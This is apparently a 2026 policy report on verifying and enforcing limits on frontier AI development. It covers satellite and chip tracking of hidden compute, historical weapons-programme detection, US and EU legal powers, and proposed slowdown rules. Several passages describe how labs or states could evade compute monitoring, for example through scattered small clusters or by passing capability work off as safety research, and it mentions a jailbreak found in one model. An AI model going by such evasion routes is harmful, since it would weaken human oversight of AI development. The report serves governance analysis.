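Very large sites are hard to hide. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city, and transmission lines on that scale are visible even in public satellite images. A government could avoid the power lines by generating electricity on site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power needs of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce. But even a classified programme has probably bought its chips from a supplier that keeps sales records.

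These records can help identify who owns most frontier AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But knowing who owns the chips doesn't always reveal where they are. Epoch had located facilities holding only 15% of the chips, partly because it looked only for large facilities.

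An intelligence agency, or two governments working together, could do better. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips under its proposed agreement, Plan A, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Based on Epoch's count, the missing 1.5% would still be about 300,000 chips, well over twice as many as Huawei has running at Horinger. They would probably be scattered among many owners, but a government that planned ahead could gather some of them in one place.

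Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 MW but may miss smaller ones. A 10 MW site holds roughly 10,000 H100s and, under the assumptions used for Horinger, would need about 290 days for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. A run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would take 29 days there, or 290 days at a site a tenth the size. Sites too small to detect reliably will also be able to do more over time, because computing per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Two years of that improvement would cut 290 days to about 113.

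*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many small clusters. Each cluster might look like an ordinary office server room.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as the compute needed for a dangerous model shrinks, finding hidden sites becomes impossible sooner than tracking new chips or supervising known ones. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so if inspectors followed each new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when an agreement began. Without an agreement, an agency has to keep searching. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor foreign compute without the other country's cooperation.

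### The observability problem

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that the number of chips a project has may not be a good guide to how capable its models are. A rival can count data centres, but it can't photograph a better algorithm, a new model design or a way of learning from less data. Arnold's example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek had developed the model for considerably less than American labs were spending, and officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

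The speed of foreign AI progress surprised intelligence agencies again in 2026. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months away. Officials told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that Chinese and Japanese models had gained on American models faster than the agencies expected.

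Intentions are just as hard to judge. Arnold imagines American analysts watching China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that it is racing for superintelligence, when it is preparing a national cloud-computing service. The US might then sabotage the project and provoke retaliation needlessly. Analysts could also miss a new kind of model until it was too late to respond. A state that fears sabotage has a reason to make its progress look slower than it is. Agents sent to watch a rival's lab could also steal its methods, so the rival may treat all such spying as theft.

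Anthropic's figures support Arnold's point about algorithms. Kaplan, who disclosed that most 2026 Claude models took under 10²⁶ operations to train, also wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. Public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high, even though the people making them could read Anthropic's announcements, use its products and talk to its former staff. A foreign agency assessing a closed lab would have less information.

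Some improvements don't require a new base model. In Kaplan's data, Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining. But according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Much of that difference came from later training, so an analyst who waited for a big new pretraining run would have missed the improvement.

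Outsiders can also miss a change in the pace of AI progress for months. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the error rate of OpenAI's base models had been falling about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the previous four years. Outsiders could calculate this only after OpenAI published the figures in late November. Even then, the significance of the faster fall was unclear, because tests of the finished models' capabilities hadn't shown an equally large speed-up.

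Compute still matters. Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a lab needs far more of it for experiments than for the final training run. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) took the Anthropic figures as really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the figures described only "most" Claude models, so the strongest ones could have used more. Nesov guessed that even with the newest methods, a lab would still need about 10²⁶ operations to match Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's top models.

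Counting chips can show that a country with very few is unlikely to be leading, but it helps much less in judging how close a well-supplied lab is to a dangerous capability, which is what an official deciding whether to act needs to know. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think states can probably see each other's projects fairly well for now, because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change.

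### How much does one sign prove?

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an agency has a list of 1,000 suspected sites and that 5% of them, or 50, hold a forbidden project. Some sign, such as an unusual pattern of power use, appears at 80% of the guilty sites and 10% of the innocent ones. The agency will then see it at 40 guilty sites and 95 innocent ones. The chance that a site with the sign is guilty is

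40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 30%

The sign is eight times as common at sites with a dangerous project as at other sites, but most sites that show it have no such project, because sites without one are far more numerous.

A second sign with the same rates, independent of the first, would appear on average at 32 of the 40 guilty sites that show the first sign and at 9.5 of the 95 innocent ones. The chance that a site with both signs is guilty is therefore 32 / 41.5, or about 77%. But requiring both signs would miss 18 of the 50 guilty sites.

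This calculation depends on the two signs being independent. Suppose the second sign is heavy cooling, and half the innocent sites with odd power use also show it, because both come from running a lot of chips. Then 47.5 innocent sites remain instead of 9.5, and the chance that a site with both signs is guilty is only 40%. The result also depends on how many sites are guilty to begin with. If only 5 of the 1,000 were, two independent signs would give about a 24% chance of guilt.

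These error rates also affect deterrence. In the earlier example, a lab gained 10 by carrying on and lost 30 if the government responded, which had a 0.8 chance of happening after detection. If the government accuses a site after one sign, a guilty site is 70 percentage points more likely to be accused than an innocent one, so staying innocent reduces the lab's expected loss by 0.7 × 0.8 × 30 = 16.8. If the government waits for two signs, the gap is 63 points and the reduction is about 15. Both exceed the 10 the lab gains by carrying on, so either rule deters it. But a government that knows 70% of its accusations under the one-sign rule are false will hesitate to act on them. If the chance of a response falls to 0.4, the reduction under that rule drops to 8.4, which is too small to deter the lab. Waiting for more evidence can therefore make a threat stronger, if there is time.

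### The record on secret weapons

Agencies have been looking for hidden weapons programmes for decades.

| Case | How long it stayed hidden | What exposed it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | About 16 years, from 1973 | Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989; Ken Alibek, a more senior one, followed to the US in 1992 | Western pressure, site visits from 1991 and a Russian admission in 1992 |
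| Iraqi uranium enrichment | About 9 years, from 1982 | Defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, then a defector and UN inspectors | Inspectors dismantled the programme, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted stronger inspection rules in 1997 |
| Syria's reactor | About 6 years, from 2001 | Photographs that Israeli intelligence obtained in 2007 | Israel destroyed the reactor |
| Iran's Fordow enrichment site | About 3 years | Western intelligence agencies; three governments went public in September 2009 | Inspections, then tougher UN sanctions in 2010 |
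| Iran's Natanz enrichment site | About 2 years after building began | An exiled opposition group went public in August 2002 | IAEA visits and a temporary halt to enrichment |
| Iraq's supposed weapons, 2002 | There was no active programme to hide | Searches after the 2003 invasion | Stricter American standards for analysis |

The dates measure the time until each secret became public or a key source came forward. Agencies sometimes knew earlier, as they did with Fordow. The table also leaves out any programme that nobody has found, so it may make the agencies look better than they are.

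The Soviet case is the closest to AI. Biopreparat, the organisation at the centre of the programme, looked like a civilian drug company and employed tens of thousands of people. American satellites could photograph its plants, but a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some respected Western scientists found the explanation plausible. The British learned what the buildings were for only when Pasechnik told them. The Soviet government kept denying the programme's existence, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it only in 1992.

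Iraq's nuclear program escaped notice partly because it enriched uranium with calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that the US had abandoned after the Second World War as too inefficient. Western analysts were looking for purchases of centrifuge parts and paid little attention to a technique they considered obsolete. IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear complex at Tuwaitha and checked the materials Iraq had declared, while secret work went on in other buildings there. An AI project that took an unfashionable technical route might also stay hidden because analysts were watching for other methods.

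Syria's reactor shows why analysts state their confidence separately for each claim. American officials said in 2008 that they had high confidence that the building was a nuclear reactor. On the intelligence alone, they had low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they hadn't found a plant for extracting plutonium from its fuel. President George W. Bush wrote in *Decision Points* (2010) that he turned down Israel's request to bomb the reactor because of this low confidence. Purpose would be even harder to establish with AI, because a developer can train a forbidden model on the same chips it uses to serve customers a month later.

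In an October 2002 estimate, American intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake, judging that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements. Analysts had missed so much before 1991 that they expected Iraq to be hiding things, and some treated a lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment. Much of the biological case came from reports that seemed independent but repeated the claims of one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball.

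Defectors can therefore expose a secret or invent one. Still, people with inside knowledge contributed to most of the correct findings in the table, usually by explaining a building already visible in satellite images. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that human sources will become more important because AI will make technical collection cheap but also spread disinformation and noise. It was written by an officer who recruits spies and may therefore favor this view, but the historical record also points to the importance of human sources.

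*Misestimation* (Montgomery and Mount, 2014) examined American estimates of many countries' nuclear programmes and found them too high for some countries and too low for others. Policymakers therefore cannot correct for the errors simply by adjusting every estimate in the same direction.

The time it takes to detect a project may be the worst problem for AI. The quickest exposure in the table took about two years. Leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so a project that stayed secret for two years could go through several generations of models. Nuclear programmes were slow partly because they had to build reactors or enrichment plants first, but an AI project can start with chips its government already owns. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued in June 2026 that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos.

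### Assessing a lab at home

US intelligence agencies have much better access to American labs than to foreign ones, but less freedom to spy on them. The National Security Act of 1947 bars the CIA from any police or internal-security role. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally requires an agency to persuade a special court that a target is a foreign power or its agent before wiretapping them inside the US for intelligence purposes. American companies have much the same protection as citizens. Congress passed the 1978 law after a Senate investigation found that agencies had spied on civil rights leaders and opponents of the Vietnam War.

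Training a dangerous model isn't in itself a crime, so the FBI usually has no criminal case to pursue. It can investigate a foreign spy inside a lab and may learn about the lab in the process, but it can't use the investigation as an excuse to inspect the lab's research.

The agencies therefore depend largely on the labs' cooperation. Lab employees with security clearances can discuss threats with officials in secret, and the agencies can test models against classified information, as the NSA does under the June executive order. An official can learn far more by asking an engineer what a training run is for than by counting the fans on a data center's roof. But the lab chooses what to show and can stop cooperating. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, worries that strong systems could fall outside the order while still in development. It wants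 developers to disclose any system at least as capable as their current best, at any stage of development.

Secrecy also weakens the assessment. Outside scientists can't check a classified finding, and most of the lab's own researchers may never hear of it. In 2002 CIA analysts argued that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for centrifuges. Centrifuge specialists at the Energy Department correctly thought they were for rockets. Few people outside the labs know as much about training frontier models as those specialists knew about centrifuges, so a secret assessment could easily leave out the people best able to correct it.

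In June 2026 Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI, replacing one from the Biden administration. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet*, it directs defence and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly, from several companies, and to build secure computing centres to run them. It also creates a reserve of outside AI experts, which could ease the shortage of knowledge. The memorandum commits the agencies to never using AI for "unlawful surveillance against the American people", so existing law still sets the limits on surveillance.

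The measures in the fact sheet aim to make the agencies better users of AI. They require systems in the field to be robust and controllable, but they don't require anyone to judge whether a lab's next project is too dangerous to continue. Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable or change, without prior approval, an AI system that troops depend on. There are good military reasons for this, but a lab that discovered a serious flaw in such a model might need the government's permission to withdraw it.

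### Can agencies that want the technology judge it fairly?

The agencies that would assess a powerful model may also want to use it. In May 2026 the Department of War agreed with eight leading AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. An agency that wants to use these systems has a reason to find the next American model safe enough and to describe foreign projects as alarming, since both conclusions support faster development in the United States.

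In the late 1950s and early 1960s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. The Air Force wanted more missiles of its own, and its intelligence branch gave the highest estimates of the Soviet force. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they also had an interest in the answer, and their intelligence branches gave much lower estimates. By September 1961, after satellites had photographed more of the country, the agreed estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was closer to the Army and Navy estimates.

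Defenders of the agencies reply that nobody else knows enough about the threats. Only the agencies can see reports of a foreign spy inside a lab or an intercepted message about a rival's plans. Some judgements about the models also depend on secrets. In 2025 Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on a filter for dangerous nuclear questions, because only someone who knows weapons design can tell which answers would help somebody build a bomb. A panel of independent academics without clearances would be more impartial but would miss much of this.

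This is a good argument for having the agencies supply evidence, but a weaker one for letting them decide what that evidence means for policy. A government could give their findings to cleared experts who have no stake in buying the models, and keep the agencies' disagreements in the final report. At present, intelligence and Pentagon officials help lead the Super Intelligence Force, so representatives of the models' users would be among the first to weigh the evidence. Including the disagreements would take little effort, and it might have helped in 2002. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and the Energy Department doubted the claim about the tubes. Both objections were in the classified estimate, but the government played them down in the version it published.

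## What legal powers could a government use to slow or stop a lab?

Officials who decide that a lab's project is too dangerous need legal authority to demand information, restrict the release of a finished model, or halt training and internal use. A halt would slow automated AI research the most, but it has the weakest basis in current law.

| Power | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
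| Demand information | Fairly strong | Explicit in the AI Act |
| Restrict a release | Plausible for a model's weights, doubtful for use over the internet | Explicit, but only for the EU market |
| Halt training or internal use | No law made for it, though a president might stretch several | Very little before a model reaches the market |

The Institute for Law and AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* (2024) reviewed existing American laws and concluded that they could not support a full system for tracking and licensing frontier AI, though several could support part of one.

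### Demanding information

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president collect information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" for national defence. Congress has widened the Act's definition of national defence several times. In October 2023 President Biden used the Act in an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training runs, security and safety tests. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

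The repeal did not change the statute, so a president could require the reports again with a new order. Critics of Biden's order said the Act was about production and couldn't support restrictions. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* called that argument legally dubious, but noted that officials had mostly used the power for one-off surveys of an industry rather than indefinite reporting. Congress also has to keep renewing this part of the Act, and the term in force in 2024 ran only to September 2025.

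The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also demand confidential business information to study an industry, without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. The Super Intelligence Force does not have this power, but one of its vice chairs runs the FTC.

### Restricting a release: the Fable order

In June 2026 the US government forced a frontier model off the market for the first time. Amazon had found a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's two newest models, and officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, Anthropic refused. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off every foreign national, including those on its own staff, from Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so within hours it cut off everyone.

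The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Sacks said it made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described it as a narrow trick that had found a few minor, already known flaws, which other companies' public models could also find. It added that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that applying the same standard to everyone would therefore stop nearly all new releases.

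The order was an "is informed" letter, which requires a company to get a licence for certain exports. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce had often used them to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Whether the letter was lawful depends on what counts as an export. Sending a model's weights abroad probably counts, as does showing them to a foreign employee in California. But when someone in Paris types a question into Claude, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only text comes back. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal framework plausible on its face but doubted that remote use is an export. Export controls haven't traditionally covered foreigners' use of American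 software over the internet, which is why the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend them to remote access.

Commerce could reply that a foreign lab can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. A programmer can also recover a program's source code from its machine-readable version, yet the rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the US as an export. The letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, to justify a ban on all foreigners.

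A customer sued on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, 18 days after imposing them, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The main legal question may now never be answered.

The weak legal basis hardly mattered, because Anthropic obeyed at once. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes a pattern of labs giving way to officials who have no clear authority over them. OpenAI temporarily held back its 5.6 series when officials asked, and Anthropic dropped a plan to give more organisations access to Mythos. A lab with many other regulatory problems in Washington has good reason not to challenge the legality of a request.

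However, the order did little to slow research. It didn't mention training, and Anthropic's American staff could keep using both models. Its main effect on the lab's work would have been to lock out foreign researchers, who may include some of the people best able to fix the flaw.

### Halting training or internal use

No federal statute explicitly gives the government power to stop a training run. The closest thing to a stop order is another part of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. A president could reserve scarce chips for labs that meet safety rules, or order the other labs to put different work first. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* called this a more aggressive use of the law than any before it. No president had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. During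 the Covid pandemic, the government used a related power to change the order in which companies filled contracts, so that masks and ventilators would be made faster.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block transactions that involve a foreign country or national, after declaring an emergency that comes wholly or largely from abroad. A president could use it to block a lab's dealings with foreign customers and investors. It is poorly suited to stopping an American company from training a model in its own American data centre, and it exempts "informational materials", which may include a model's output. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the Act doesn't authorise tariffs, so courts would probably be sceptical if a president tried to use it in another new way.

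The other candidates are weaker or narrower:

- **Communications Act of 1934.** In an emergency the president can close or take over certain devices that emit radio waves and could serve as navigational aids. A lawyer could argue that this includes the computers in a data centre, but courts might well disagree.
- **Consumer protection law.** The FTC can act against unfair practices and has reached settlements that made companies delete models built on illegally collected data. It would have to go lab by lab.
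- **Weapons laws.** The government can ask a court to stop someone from disclosing nuclear weapons secrets or knowingly helping to make biological or chemical weapons. Nobody has used these laws against a general-purpose technology.
- **Copyright.** A court could forbid a lab to train on copyrighted books, which might stop big runs for a while. This became less likely in June 2025, when two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies on whether such training was fair use. It also has nothing to do with danger.

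Federal contracts may be a better tool. Courts let presidents attach conditions to them fairly freely, so a president could refuse to buy from any lab that trains a model without an outside safety review. A lab could avoid this condition by giving up government work. The government could respond by also forbidding its other contractors to deal with the lab, which *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* describes as novel but likely to survive in court.

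### Could Washington impose a slowdown now?

The AI Futures Project thinks the government could require American companies to pace frontier development today, and that this would take little time to set up. A commenter under its proposal replied that no law allows this. Any agency rule would need a public consultation, which often takes 12 to 24 months, and would then face lawsuits. A new statute would also be slow. Sarbanes-Oxley, the accounting law that followed the collapse of Enron, took about eight months, and the Dodd-Frank Act took about 15 after the financial crisis. The commenter estimated a total of four to six years, including time to set up and fund a regulator.

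That estimate looks too long for an emergency. The Fable order skipped consultation, and Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the September 2001 attacks. But the commenter is right about current law. The AI Futures Project's claim makes more sense as a prediction about what labs would do if the president told them to stop. They would probably comply for a few weeks, as Anthropic did in June. A lab that stood to lose its lead for a year would have a much stronger reason to sue and, under current law, a good chance of winning.

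### What the EU can order

The European Commission's powers are much clearer. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents, test a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. If a test raises serious and well-supported concern about a risk on a European scale, the Commission can request measures to reduce that risk. It can also request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that ignores any of these requests faces the same fines as for breaking the Act's other rules on these models. A panel of 60 scientists can send the Commission formal alerts about dangerous models; Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported the panel's appointment in June 2026.

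The Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. European courts have not had time to settle the extent of these powers in the four months since enforcement began.

The Commission can take a model off the European market, which would cost an American lab a good deal of revenue, but it can't stop the lab from training the next one in the United States. The Act exempts research done before a model reaches the market. Its preamble also says that developers' duties don't extend to a model used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. A lab that kept its strongest model for its own researchers could argue that this exception applies.

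### Bills in Congress

The most ambitious federal bill is the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published as a discussion draft in June 2026. (Leicht calls it the FRONTIER Act.) It would require developers of frontier models to hire auditors licensed by CAISI, the government's testing office. The auditors would judge whether a lab's precautions were good enough, as well as whether it followed its own rules.

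The draft didn't force a lab to act on an audit, but an aide to Trahan told Transformer that the version they planned to introduce would make companies do whatever the auditor thought necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. This could include stopping a training run, so in practice that version might give the United States its first legal power to halt one.

In return, the draft would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Several safety groups opposed it for this reason. House Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a success before the November elections, and Republican leaders reportedly also had doubts. The draft had not become law by early December, and it will have to be reintroduced if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

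A 2025 Senate bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would bar companies from deploying an advanced model unless they took part in a federal testing programme. Companies that broke this rule would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

The labs disagree about this kind of power. Amodei wrote in June that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model that outside testers find too dangerous. In a policy paper published the same month, OpenAI accepted compulsory testing but said CAISI shouldn't be able to approve or block a release.

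### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government's longest fight with a lab in 2026 was over its demand that the lab remove safeguards. Anthropic's contracts forbade the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow any lawful use. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept, and on 26 February Anthropic refused. Amodei wrote that day that the Pentagon had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to remove the safeguards.

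Hegseth instead declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon keep a company's products out of its systems and bar contractors from using them on Pentagon work. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the Pentagon said it feared the company might alter or disable Claude during an operation. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive military mission abroad. Anthropic said this was a misunderstanding and that it had no remote off switch.

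Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws, and the courts reached opposite results. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the Pentagon had illegally retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it due process, though MeriTalk notes that she left the department free to choose another supplier. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold the designation under a broader law from 2018. The majority held that the law covers any risk that someone will alter a product so as to deny its use, whatever the motive.

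Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant sabotage and deception, not a supplier openly enforcing the terms of its contract. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands" or risk the same label. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court probably will, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

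Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute defends the Pentagon's position, arguing that a company can decline the government's business but can't become part of military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". This is a reasonable argument for the Pentagon to buy from another company, but a less persuasive one for barring every defence contractor from using Claude in its Pentagon work, when the Pentagon itself wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months.

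The case is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use the same tools for safety. The government made a credible threat and carried it out, and Anthropic refused publicly, so nobody had to detect noncompliance. Anthropic still didn't give in, even though it told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A lab that thought it was a few months from superintelligence might be at least as stubborn about a demand to stop.

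The appeals court's reading could also penalise caution. If motive doesn't matter, a lab that withdrew a model from military users because it had found a dangerous flaw might count as a supply-chain risk. But the ruling shows that courts may give the Pentagon a lot of freedom over what it buys, which a future administration could try to use to demand more safeguards.

### Antitrust and joint slowdowns

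A lab can slow down on its own without breaking competition law. An agreement among rivals to slow down is riskier, because American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output, and good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

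On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss safety, while OpenAI's Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

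The case looks weak if it rests only on public statements. Courts require evidence of an agreement, and companies that say similar things or behave alike haven't necessarily made one. Companies are also allowed to jointly ask the government for a rule, even one that would reduce competition. But even a weak lawsuit can discourage lawyers from approving a meeting between two labs' safety teams.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, such as Amodei's waiver, but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for sharing test results or warnings about a flaw. It would give less protection to a deal to delay training runs, because private parties can sue regardless of what regulators have said.

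Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers stronger antitrust protection. It lets companies make a voluntary agreement for national defence with the president's approval, and gives them a legal defence if they face antitrust suits for carrying it out. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate the supply of medical equipment. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* suggested that labs could use it to agree on a pause or a set pace for larger training runs. Unlike the Act's compulsory powers, this section doesn't expire. It is probably the best existing legal route to a joint slowdown, if the labs want one and the president agrees.

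### Whether a president would use these powers

Most of the American powers belong to the president, and Trump's position shifted in autumn 2026. On 14 September he called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). By early November he was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the US far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

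None of this suggests that he would order a general slowdown. But in June, three months before the "hoax" remark, his administration pulled a leading model off the market over a single jailbreak. It seems willing to act quickly against a specific danger that officials can picture, such as a hacking tool, but unwilling to restrain the whole industry. This makes the chance of a government response, the *q* in the deterrence condition, hard for labs to estimate. It may be high for a cyber incident and close to zero for a training run that has harmed nobody yet.

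### Punishing enemies, or taking over

Powers that depend so much on one person's judgement are easy to abuse. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to apply the Fable controls to rival models with similar hacking abilities. Hegseth celebrated the controls as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out. Neither shows that the order was revenge, since Amazon's warning was about Fable, but other labs could reasonably conclude that it helps to stay on good terms with the administration.

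Punishing labs for political reasons also weakens deterrence. In the earlier example, a lab that carried on had a 0.4 chance of losing 30 to punishment, so stopping reduced its expected loss by 12, more than the 10 it gained by carrying on. If the lab also faces a 0.2 chance of the same punishment for political reasons, whatever it does, its total chance of punishment is 0.52 if it carries on and 0.2 if it stops. Stopping then reduces its expected loss by only 0.32 × 30 = 9.6, so the lab carries on. A statute that applied published criteria to every lab and provided quick review by a judge would make the threat fairer and more effective.

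The government could also take a lab over and speed it up. Seizing one would be hard without Congress. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize steel mills on his own authority. But the government can gain influence more gradually, through classified contracts, control over releases and part-ownership. It took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in 2025. According to Transformer, senior officials were discussing stakes in the big AI companies in June 2026, and Altman had offered Trump some of OpenAI's shares.

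Some people who want a slowdown might welcome government control of the leading labs, because the government could end the race between them and guard their models better. But foreign rivals would remain, and they are the main reason American officials give for going faster. The Pentagon and intelligence agencies would also be among the most eager customers for the technology. Leicht expects government control to keep growing anyway with each security scare, and would rather spread it among civilian agencies, Congress and outside evaluators than leave it with the intelligence agencies.

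## What would a slowdown order require, and how would compliance be checked?

A government with clear legal authority would still have to decide exactly what to forbid. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) says that nobody knows what "pacing" would involve, so opponents attack plans that supporters don't have, and supporters promise benefits that may never arrive.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published one of the most detailed proposals, a set of four rules that the US government could impose on American labs. The group advocates a slowdown and, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. It worked out the August proposals in about a week and calls them tentative. It would have the government start with the simplest rule, then limit either compute or the models used for research, and eventually regulate risk directly.

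### All compute on outside inference

The simplest order would let labs use their compute only to serve outside customers and make them leave any spare chips idle. This would rule out all training, and an inspector would only need to check whether each job serves an outside customer.

A lab could evade a slowdown order by getting a customer to do the forbidden work. The customer could use the lab's model to generate training data, grade the data and sell it to the lab for use after the order ends. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid labs to buy AI-generated data or to train on any data they retain from serving customers. It offers no way to stop engineers from continuing to find cheaper ways to run models.

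The order would also take chips away from safety researchers. The group would like to exempt some of their work, but inspectors would then have to distinguish safety research from capability research, which aims to make models more capable. The group therefore treats the full stop as a temporary measure until the government can enforce a more selective one.

### Minimum shares of compute

Under the next proposal, a lab would have to use at least 70% of its compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research. A lab with 1,000,000 chips would have to use at least 700,000 for customers and 250,000 for safety, leaving at most 50,000 for capability research.

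The obvious way for a lab to cheat is to label capability research as safety research. The two overlap a good deal, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. The AI Futures Project would make labs publish the code and results of everything they run on the safety chips, rather than ask auditors to separate the two kinds of research. A lab that used those chips for capability research would pay for all of it, and its competitors could use the results too. Labs could keep some details secret, such as a model's architecture, and ask auditors to approve further exceptions.

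However, a lab forced to publish may keep its best models and methods out of its safety experiments, even though those most need study. The group suggests starting with a safety share of about 5%, low enough to be harmless even if all of it went to capability research, and raising it to 25% once the publication rules work.

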